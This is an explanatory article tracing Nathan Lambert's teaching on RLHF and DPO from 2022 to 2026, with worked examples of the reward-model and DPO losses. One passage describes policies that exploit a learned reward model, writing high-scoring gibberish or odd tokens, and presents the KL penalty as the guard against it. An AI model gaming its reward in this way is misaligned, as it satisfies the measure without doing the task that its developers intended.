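# Nathan Lambert's 2023 account of reinforcement learning from human feedback

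## Nathan Lambert, RLHF and the recordings that exist

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from their choices to score answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022.

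In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk at MIT, Eric Mitchell dated a "phase shift" in public interest, investment and research priorities to that release, and called RLHF the key method behind ChatGPT's capabilities. Few people could explain it to outsiders. Most researchers who worked on language had not needed reinforcement learning. Meta's researchers wrote in their July 2023 Llama 2 paper that reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field for those in the NLP research community" (natural language processing). Nathan Lambert read that line aloud near the start of *RLHF 201*, a lecture on the Latent Space podcast.

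Lambert was a reinforcement learning researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets and publishes software for using them. Nine days after ChatGPT appeared, he and three co-authors published Hugging Face's explanation of the method, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*. It went viral, and he has been explaining RLHF in public ever since.

### Language models, policies and rewards

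A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives each entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, as Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts it, the model repeats this prediction one step at a time, with each new token joining the text that the next prediction starts from. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

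p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large body of text. At each position, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(actual next token). The loss at a position is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

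That number doesn't measure whether the text is any good. A confident falsehood in the training text counts as much as a careful correction. The Hugging Face article's case for human feedback starts from this problem. People want stories to be inventive, encyclopedia entries to be true and code to work, and nobody knows how to write one loss function that captures all of these qualities. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, only compare a text with a reference text by simple rules.

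One partial remedy is instruction tuning, which Diyi Yang's *Learning from Human Feedback*, slides for a Stanford course, describes as collecting pairs of instructions and outputs across many tasks and fine-tuning the model on them. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from text that someone considers a good reply. Yang's first objection is that good answers are expensive to collect. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The Latent Space lecture gives the example of a person who would struggle to write a poem but can easily say whether they like one. RLHF takes advantage of this difference, so it usually comes after instruction tuning, when the model can already produce answers worth comparing.

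The other half of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which Lambert describes as a way of looking at the world through trial, error and feedback. An agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. For a walking robot, the state might be the angles of its joints, the action a set of motor commands and the reward the distance it covers. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected reward.

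To apply this to text, one treats the language model itself as the policy. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The Hugging Face article puts the usual number of possible actions at about 50,000, and the number of possible inputs at roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the input's length. For a prompt of only ten tokens that is already around 10⁴⁷. No training run could visit more than a sliver of them, so the method depends on a pretrained model that can carry what it learns from one prompt over to others. The aim is then to find the policy π that maximises

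E[r(x, y)], with the prompt x drawn from a dataset and the answer y written by π.

In RLHF, a learned reward model supplies the score r, and in the standard 2023 recipe the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises it.

Reinforcement learning is a slightly forced fit for language models, and on Latent Space Lambert called this view of them "pretty contrived". A robot has to discover how its actions change the world, whereas a language model's action just adds a token to the end of the text. In the basic set-up, the model also gets only one score, when the answer is complete.

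### From Berkeley to Trillium Labs

Lambert studied electrical engineering and went to Berkeley in August 2017 for a doctorate on microelectromechanical systems, machines small enough to sit on a chip. He gives the fullest account of what followed in *Farewell Ai2*, an essay in Interconnects, the newsletter he founded. He decided on arrival that AI was "obviously the thing" he should be doing. He asked prominent reinforcement learning professors such as Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel to advise him, but was turned down. One of Levine's postdoctoral researchers took him on in 2018 or 2019.

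*Nathan Lambert*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists his internships at Facebook AI and DeepMind and his two advisers, Kristofer Pister, who worked on microsystems at Berkeley, and Roberto Calandra of Meta AI Research. By the time he finished his studies in 2022, he was working on robotics and model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and uses the predictions to choose its actions.

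He joined Hugging Face in May 2022 and, in his own harsh summary, wasted his time there until ChatGPT came out. Then the article became popular, and the company decided that he should build a team around its success. He says of that period, "In 2023 I learned NLP and about language models." So many newcomers' guide to RLHF knew reinforcement learning thoroughly but was still learning about language models.

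This makes it more important to credit Louis Castricato, the article's second author and the founder of CarperAI, an open-source group that was building RLHF software. Lambert later interviewed Castricato for the Interconnects podcast and said that people now pointed to Lambert as the face of RLHF, but that he had seen Castricato that way. He also said Castricato had provided most of the information in the first Hugging Face article. The other two authors were Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla.

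Working remotely across a large time difference wore Lambert down during 2023. That July he gave a tutorial on RLHF at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Hawaii. There he met Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and learned that AI2 was hiring. He started there in October. He thinks he got the job largely because he was keen to do reinforcement learning work that appealed to AI2 but that nobody there was likely to take on. He went on to lead post-training, which is all training after pretraining, for AI2's open OLMo models.

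Lambert attributes his visibility to a "power vacuum" that formed when many senior scientists moved into closed companies just as public interest in AI surged, which gave him and a few others room to grow. This is plausible, because in late 2022 much of the practical experience with RLHF was inside OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and a researcher who was free to write about it every week had little competition. He also thinks he gets more credit for AI2's models than he deserves.

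Lambert left AI2 in mid-2026; the podcast directory Play Podcasts dates the audio version of his farewell to 2 June. He now runs Trillium Labs, which Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience* describes as a non-profit working on the open science of frontier AI. He still presented it as his new organisation on 30 November 2026, in a round-up of his autumn lectures titled *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026). Some biographies are out of date. The MATS profile describes him as founding an unnamed "stealth AI lab", and a line further down the newsletter's own page still says he trains models at AI2.

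Lambert also discloses in the newsletter that since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Mercor, which recruits experts to produce and grade training data, and to Arcee AI, which builds open models. This is relevant to his recent opinions on training data and open models, but not to what he said in 2022 and 2023.

### Where to read and hear his account

The TWIML AI Podcast, an interview show about machine learning, lists no interview with Lambert from April 2022 to December 2023 or in episodes 668 to 778, though people sometimes assume he explained RLHF there in 2023. The show did interview other guests on similar topics, including Sergey Levine, the professor who had turned Lambert down, on RLHF (episode 612, 16 January 2023), Jeff Boudier on open-source AI at Hugging Face (episode 624, 11 April 2023), and Akshita Bhagia on AI2's OLMo (episode 674, 4 March 2024).

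The existing texts and talks overlap a good deal. Lambert told Latent Space that he tries to redo his RLHF lecture every six to twelve months. He said that not much more is known each time, but "we have a bit of better way of saying what we don't know." The date of each version therefore matters.

The earliest is the Hugging Face article, which Lambert and his co-authors published on 9 December 2022. It is still the best place to begin. They explain pretraining, the reward model and the reinforcement learning step, survey the open-source tools of the time, and are frank about how much remained untested. Teachers soon began using the article, and Yang credits it by name in the Stanford slides. The online version has changed since publication, so it needs a little care as evidence of what Lambert thought in December 2022. The reading list includes the Llama 2 paper, which came out seven months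 later, and the acknowledgements include thanks to readers for corrections, one of them to a formula.

On 13 December 2022 Hugging Face hosted a lecture that expanded on the article. The recording, "From Zero to ChatGPT", is the closest record of how Lambert explained RLHF in the first weeks of public excitement. The syllabus on Class Central, a course directory, lists a history of reinforcement learning, followed by the technical part, a comparison of ChatGPT with Anthropic's work, and a question session that covered the open-source community.

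That last subject was in the title of the talk Lambert gave on 9 March 2023, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Pathways to Open Reproduction of ChatGPT* (Lambert, 2023). The 51 slides also include some of his forecasts from that spring. He expected generative AI to help graduate students write code and email and display results. He expected it to become the "substrate of the internet" for everyone else, producing all the content that did not have to be of the highest quality, partly from human prompts and partly through autonomous systems.

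The ICML tutorial of 24 July 2023 is the last major item from Lambert's time at Hugging Face. Unlike the article, it was for machine learning researchers at one of their main conferences, many of whom could have followed the reinforcement learning without help. By then he had also worked with language models for half a year. That summer he put together the intuitions behind an essay on how RLHF actually works, which he later named among his more popular pieces.

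Lambert had been at AI2 for about three months by the time of the Latent Space episode of 11 January 2024. The episode is a re-recording, with slides, of a lecture he had recently given at Stanford, and it runs for well over an hour. The first twenty minutes or so cover intellectual history, which the 2022 article hardly touches. Lambert asks what someone has to believe before RLHF makes sense: that optimising a reward works at scale, that one can measure preferences at all, and that one can pool those of many people. He also raises some of his doubts about the method in this part.

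The history is the most original part of the episode, but it also needs the most caution, because Lambert is talking quickly about other people's fields. For example, he describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem as a way to weight probabilities "of different people". The theorem is about one decision-maker. If that person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms of consistency, then there is a utility function u such that the person prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when A has the higher expected u. The theorem does not justify adding up the utilities of different people, which is the step RLHF needs when it trains one reward model on the choices of many annotators. Lambert lists the pooling of preferences as a separate assumption, so the slip does little damage to his argument, but a listener could easily conclude that a theorem from the 1940s justifies the pooling.

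The last of the early recordings is Super Data Science's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF), with Dr. Nathan Lambert*, released on 11 June 2024, while Lambert was at AI2. He talks with the host, Jon Krohn, and the episode is probably the easiest of the recordings for a general listener. Krohn's summary (2024) covers the method's origins, alternatives to RLHF and the effect of generative AI on education.

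The order of topics also changed. On Latent Space, Lambert took an hour to reach direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. According to the timed list of topics on Podchaser, DPO comes up seven and a half minutes into Krohn's interview, straight after a discussion of why AI should be open. The interviewers' questions explain some of the difference, but DPO had also become much harder to leave until the end.

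## How Lambert explained the method, December 2022 to July 2023

In his March 2023 talk, Lambert asked on one slide how anyone would code a loss function for what is fair, ethical or safe. He put the motivation for RLHF on the next slide: "Do not write a loss function for preferences, model them!" The hard parts are collecting good comparisons, turning them into scores and then raising the scores without damaging the model.

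### From video clips to InstructGPT

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people recognise when they see them but can't easily demonstrate or describe in code, such as a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of video clips and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on the rewards it predicted while contractors compared more clips. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip.

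On Latent Space, Lambert highlighted a surprising result from this work, that in some environments the agent learned faster from human comparisons than from the true reward. He attributed this to people seeing a stretch of behaviour, whereas an ordinary reward depends on a single state. He misremembered the comparisons as being between complete trajectories, when the clips lasted only one or two seconds. Their length affected how much human time the method needed, because people judged short clips nearly as fast as single states.

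OpenAI then applied the method to language, starting with summarisation. Lambert's March slides include a Reddit post by someone wondering whether to leave a job for a computer science PhD. The summary from the language model without RLHF repeats that the writer is worried about the future. The RLHF model's summary is odd in places, but it covers the actual dilemma and includes the question of whether anyone has done a PhD purely for the research.

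The version that others copied was InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, its 2020 language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team made them with the help of about 40 contractors. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, the team used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels.

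The main result was that contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. These figures combine the effects of the written answers and RLHF. A fairer test of what the comparisons and PPO added is to compare InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the written answers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time in that comparison. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had not just learned the tastes of one small group.

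The choice of baseline matters even more for truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks where the answer should come from the supplied text. In his mid-2023 Interconnects essay *How RLHF actually works*, however, Lambert cited their paper as showing that the reinforcement learning step had increased hallucination relative to the instruction-tuned model.

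### Which three stages?

The accounts all describe the same pipeline in three stages, but they divide it differently. In the Hugging Face article, Lambert and his co-authors count pretraining, training the reward model and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues assume pretraining and start with fine-tuning on written answers. At ICML in July 2023, Lambert's co-presenter counted pretraining, fine-tuning and then everything to do with preferences.

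The main uncertainty was whether a model needed instruction tuning before RLHF. The Hugging Face article treats this stage as optional, yet a few lines later it calls a model that "responds well to diverse instructions" core to starting RLHF. In March 2023 Lambert said that the need for instruction tuning depended on the strength of the base model. By the summer he thought RLHF seemed to need a very capable model that could already follow instructions. He had also seen instruction tuning go badly when open-source developers trained on text copied from commercial chatbots. That text was full of evasions that began "as a language model", and the resulting models were less helpful and were a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

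### Collecting the comparisons

Lambert gave the ICML tutorial with Dmitry Ustalov of Toloka, a data-labelling company. In Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024*, Lambert recommends it as a solid introduction that includes an hour from Ustalov on data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: When the Math Ain't Enough* (2023), his write-up of that half of the tutorial, Ustalov recalls asking the room who wanted to do RLHF, and every hand went up. When he asked who wanted to annotate the data, five or ten hands stayed up.

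The work starts with prompts, which should resemble what people will ask the finished model. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out early InstructGPT models, with at most 200 from any one user. For the first models, it had to ask contractors to write prompts, because customers rarely sent instruction-like prompts to plain GPT-3. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Ustalov said other teams should notice this breakdown, since standard academic datasets had a very different mix.

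The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and an annotator judges them. Ustalov compared three ways to collect these judgments. Annotators can score each answer, but people use scales differently. Lambert told Latent Space that many people had tried training on scores from 0 to 10 and that it hadn't really worked. Annotators can also rank all the answers, which feels natural, but Ustalov thought it unclear how to use a ranking in training. The third way, which most projects used, is to choose between two answers at a time.

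OpenAI collected rankings of answers and trained on pairs taken from them. Its contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs.

The process still uses two kinds of rating scale. OpenAI's contractors rated the overall quality of a single answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts or harmful advice. On Latent Space, Lambert described a scale from 1 to 8 for comparing two answers, where 1 means A is far better, 8 means B is far better, and 4 or 5 means they are close. The basic reward-model loss uses only which answer was preferred, not how strongly.

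Ustalov saw the main difficulty as getting annotators to understand the task as its designer does. He wanted written instructions to cover the goal, the interface and the steps to take, with good and bad examples and guidance for unusual cases. Companies also have to tell annotators what to do when good qualities conflict. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when it collected training data, but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what it really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the result. Lambert wondered on Latent Space why researchers don't check whether trained models do what these instructions ask. He suspected that it was too hard to trace a model's behaviour to the instructions.

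Even with good instructions, annotators disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In an experiment that split the contractors into groups, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. In a mid-2023 essay, Lambert put the reward model's agreement at 60–70% and called this the most one is likely to get from the raw data. That range is a little low, and a reward model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so there may have been room for a better one. If two annotators agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always picks the answer most annotators prefer will match a random annotator between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs of answers and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16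 on every pair.

Ustalov's favourite quality check was the golden task, a question with a known answer that the organiser mixes in with the real questions. It works less well for preferences, which are partly subjective. His remedy was to build pairs in which one answer should obviously lose, for example because it came from a weaker model or an older version of the same model.

Lambert had less experience of labelling but had tried it every few months, and he found his latest batch "very hard". He had to choose between two coherent answers, each several paragraphs long, and he usually chose on style, often without checking the facts. When Hugging Face collected its own comparisons in a hurry, many were between two bad answers, and the team didn't know whether it could use them. Lambert later made the general point in a draft of his book that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives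 shown, and that all the answers may be wrong.

Estimates of how much data the method needed grew quickly. In December 2022 the Hugging Face article estimated that most applications needed about 50,000 labelled preferences. In July 2023 Ustalov estimated more than 100,000, plus over 10,000 prompts for fine-tuning, though he admitted that such numbers came from trial and error and advised people to choose quality over size.

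### Turning choices into scores

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

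Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Since only differences count, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores before reinforcement learning so that the contractors' written answers scored zero on average.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

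loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31. In both cases the update raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, but the update is about 2.7 times as large for the unexpected choice, B. Over many comparisons, answers that people tend to choose end up with higher scores. Christiano and colleagues likened this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

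The Hugging Face article also mentions Elo, but its wording could suggest that the rankings are first turned into scores and the reward model is then trained on those scores. InstructGPT trains the reward model directly on the comparisons, and the trained model then produces the scores.

Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. A single careless click can also distort the model. If two answers' scores differ by 10 and the annotator picks the lower-scoring one by mistake, the loss is about 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and reduces the loss from such a mistake to about 3.

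In December 2022, researchers had not settled how big a reward model should be. The Hugging Face authors thought a model might need about as much capacity to judge a text as to write it. DeepMind used 70-billion-parameter models for both writing and judging, but OpenAI paired its 175-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly because reward model training was unstable at the larger size.

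### Reinforcement learning with a leash

In the last step, training the policy only to get the highest possible score goes wrong because the reward model has only learned to judge answers like those in its training data. In InstructGPT, most of these came from the instruction-tuned model. If the policy moves far away from that model, it writes text whose scores are little more than guesses, and reinforcement learning will find any that happen to be high. The Hugging Face authors warned that the policy can end up writing gibberish that scores well. On Latent Space, Lambert said that the policy might overfit to features such as punctuation and odd tokens, and that people who had tried removing the usual safeguard knew that the method "just doesn't work at all" without it.

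The safeguard is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy π now maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single answer the reward becomes

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

If an answer has a log-ratio of 5, the policy is now e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to write it as the starting model was. With a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which reduces a score of 2.0 to a reward of 1.5. Another answer with a score of 1.8 and a log-ratio of 1 would get a higher reward, 1.7, even though the reward model rates it lower.

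The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it reaches 5 for a 50-token answer if each token has become only about 10% more likely. When it is negative, the penalty becomes a small bonus for that answer, but the average over the policy's own answers never falls below zero. Only the policy generates an answer, and the frozen model computes how likely it would have been to produce the same text. The diagram in the Hugging Face article confused some readers on this point because it seems to show each model writing its own answer.

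PPO then trains the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm computes their rewards, including the penalty. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected, and less likely if they led to a worse one. It also limits how much it learns from one batch. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that had a 10% probability when the policy wrote it stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 12%, if the result was good, or falls below 8%, if the result was bad.

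This limit is separate from the KL penalty, though both keep the policy from changing too much. PPO's limit applies to each batch and resets with the next, so many small steps can still take the policy far from the original model, and the KL penalty is based on that total distance.

InstructGPT's training objective had one more term, for ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. RLHF had made the models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by adding this term. The Hugging Face article gets this slightly wrong, saying that the extra text came from the human annotation set.

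RLHF was not easy to run in 2023. It required the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value function all at once. In his March slides, Lambert described "always fighting instabilities" and advised lowering the learning rate, watching for spikes and saving checkpoints for restarts. By the summer he was also stressing the choice of prompts. He said the prompts for reinforcement learning should cover everything the reward model had learned to judge and nothing else, and he guessed that this was why so few open RLHF models had appeared.

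### What changed in his 2026 teaching

The equations have hardly changed in Lambert's lecture of 11 March 2026, where he still uses the Bradley–Terry loss and the objective with the KL penalty. He still treats InstructGPT's three steps as the classic recipe, with instruction tuning now firmly step one, and he calls instruction tuning the foundation of post-training. He notes that much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI models.

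In 2022 the recipe was the way to turn a language model into a chatbot, but it now covers less of that process. In *Lecture 1* of his 2026 course, Lambert says that during 2024 the field came to see RLHF as "one tool (that you may not even need)". DPO had made it possible to skip the reward model and PPO. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, later took over much of the computing budget. Lambert also says that reinforcement learning generally beats DPO and simpler filtering methods on final performance, but that the evidence is mixed.

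In the March lecture, he also says InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples, 100,000 preferences and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, while Tülu 3, AI2's 2024 recipe, used about a million examples and a million preferences. His InstructGPT figures are rough. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, and their 33,000 ranked prompts must have produced at least 198,000 preference pairs.

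Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Manning published in July 2026, is the fullest version of his teaching. He bought the web domain for it in May 2024 and wrote the book in public. It covers the old recipe of instruction tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning, then reasoning, DPO and related methods, synthetic data, tool use and shaping a model's character. In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, Lambert says that about a quarter of the book is on reinforcement learning and admits that the title is "a little outdated".

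Preference data has its own chapter, and the problems it describes would have been familiar to Ustalov's audience. In the Manning edition, the two main challenges are that collection is costly and complex, and that the comparisons must be between answers from the model being trained. PPO now shares its chapter with several newer algorithms.

Developers are even moving away from a single sequence of stages. Lambert and Timbers (2026) judge in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three. Their example for 2026 is MiMo Flash V2, whose developers trained many specialist models and then merged them into one.

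## RLHF in open source, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Lambert estimated that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones, and predicted that progress would "feel like nothing and then all at once." Much of his talk on reproducing ChatGPT was about what outsiders lacked. They had base models to start from, such as Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM, but nobody had openly released an instruction-tuned model as good as GPT-3.5. Academic datasets suited benchmarks better than chatbots. Good human annotation was expensive, and he repeated a rumour that OpenAI had increased its annotation budget about tenfold for ChatGPT, to millions of dollars.

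### The first tools and datasets

Outsiders did have some code, including Leandro von Werra's library TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), which let people run PPO on language models. CarperAI had started its own version, trlX, from a copy of TRL while Hugging Face wasn't maintaining the original. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, from early 2024, Castricato says he meant trlX for companies that already had an engineering team and perhaps a thousand GPUs. When ChatGPT came out, the sudden interest came mostly from bloggers.

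Castricato's account also explains why outsiders made little progress even with working code. CarperAI typically used about 100 GPUs to run PPO on models with 70 to 100 billion parameters. One program trained the model and another generated its answers, so the team had to keep copying the weights across, and never found a very good way to do it. He thought the secret of PPO was knowing when to stop a bad run. He advised launching 300 runs, killing 99% of them within the first few updates and keeping the three that looked promising. Few outsiders had the compute to discard 297 runs, though Lambert hadn't listed compute among the gaps in his March slides.

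The best-known public preference data came from Anthropic, which had released about 166,000 comparisons between an assistant's answers. Roughly three quarters were about helpfulness and the rest about harmlessness. Castricato had heard many people say they trained on this data for safety without knowing what was in it.

OpenAssistant, a project of the volunteer organisation LAION, more ambitiously tried to build the whole product. Volunteers wrote conversations and rated the replies. Lambert suspected that many of the resulting comparisons were between two bad answers, as in Hugging Face's own rushed collection. AI2 later reused the conversations for instruction tuning, keeping only the highest-rated path through each, which left 7,708 examples.

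### What Meta could collect

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), gave outsiders a detailed view of RLHF at a large company. Meta had collected 1,418,091 human comparisons. The public datasets listed alongside them in the paper had slightly more in total, about 1.5 million, but more than two thirds of those came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, in a dataset that Lambert and his Hugging Face colleagues had assembled. Meta's comparisons were between answers from its own chatbot, in conversations that averaged almost four turns.

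Meta also kept collecting new comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The team used these grades to train the reward model to put a wider gap between the scores when the preference was strong. New comparisons arrived every week and improved the reward model, which helped to train a better chatbot. Annotators then compared the new chatbot's answers. Touvron and colleagues thought this was necessary to keep the reward model accurate as the chatbot changed, and they went through five versions of the chatbot this way. Downloading a fixed dataset could not produce the same effect.

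Lambert first estimated that Meta's comparisons cost $20–30 million. On Latent Space in January 2024, he said he had been wrong by a factor of four because he had mixed up prompts and data points. Each turn of a conversation counts as a data point, so Meta's total might come from only 400,000 prompts. He revised his estimate to $6–8 million, "if not more", or roughly $4 to $6 per comparison. Meta released the model's weights but not this data. Lambert doubted that outsiders would have known what to do with all of it, and guessed that 20–40% would have been useful to them.

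### How DPO avoids the reward model

The reinforcement learning step turned out to be avoidable. Two months before Llama 2, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on the comparisons themselves. They started from the same goal as PPO, which is a high reward r minus a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that does best at this has a known formula:

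π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible answer to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives only two answers, A and B, equally often, and their rewards are 2.0 and 1.0. The best policy gives A 73% of the time with β = 1, and 88% of the time with a weaker penalty, β = 0.5.

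To see why no policy can do better, one can rewrite the objective for a prompt as

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the objective is highest there.

Unfortunately, nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

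r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Both answers in a comparison are replies to the same prompt, so the same β log Z(x) appears in each reward. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards, and the subtraction removes that term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

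Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and adjust it until it predicts people's choices as well as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(winner | x) / π_ref(winner | x)) − β log(π(loser | x) / π_ref(loser | x)))

This is the reward-model loss from InstructGPT with β times the log-ratio as the score. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's log-ratio rises to 5 and the loser's falls to −5, then with β = 0.1 the scores differ by 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can also fall while the winner becomes less likely, if the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

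DPO needs the policy and a frozen copy of it, and the policy doesn't have to write any answers during training. Castricato pointed out that if the frozen copy's probabilities are computed in advance, DPO takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and did at least as well at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

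The two methods share an objective, but PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. PPO also lets a developer train the reward model on one set of prompts and the policy on another. On Latent Space, Lambert said this extra control might matter at the largest scale, and that he had heard rumours that PPO-like methods could still produce the best models. He still expected more DPO models than any other kind in the next six months, because academics and open-source developers mainly wanted something they could improve and share.

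### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Lambert's rule of thumb for a new training method was to wait for a model that people used. For DPO that model was Zephyr, which a Hugging Face team including Lambert described in October 2023. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, a small open model, and instruction-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their first version would mention its lack of personal experiences when someone asked how to clean a car, a problem Lambert had noticed in other copies of commercial chatbots. They then filtered the data down to about 200,000 dialogues.

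The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with 64,000 prompts and four models' answers to each. GPT-4 had scored the answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, with no human judges involved. The team took the highest-scoring answer as the winner and picked the loser at random from the other three. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. The chat version of Llama 2, which was ten times its size and trained on Meta's human comparisons, scored 6.86. The Llama model was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and code. Tunstall and colleagues also tried DPO without instruction tuning first, and the model performed terribly, which suggested that the earlier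 stage was necessary.

Lambert later called Zephyr the first public success with RLHF. This is fair only if one excludes Llama 2, and another open model, Xwin-LM, which was trained with PPO on AI feedback, came out at about the same time. Even so, other developers could reproduce Zephyr at little expense.

The main saving was on annotators. The Latent Space hosts said a human comparison cost about $10 and a GPT-4 one a tenth of a cent. Lambert added that GPT-4 labelled preferences with around 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for people. He told individuals to "go crazy" generating data with GPT-4, despite OpenAI's terms of service, but thought companies should be more careful. OpenAI had by then reportedly cut off ByteDance for training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

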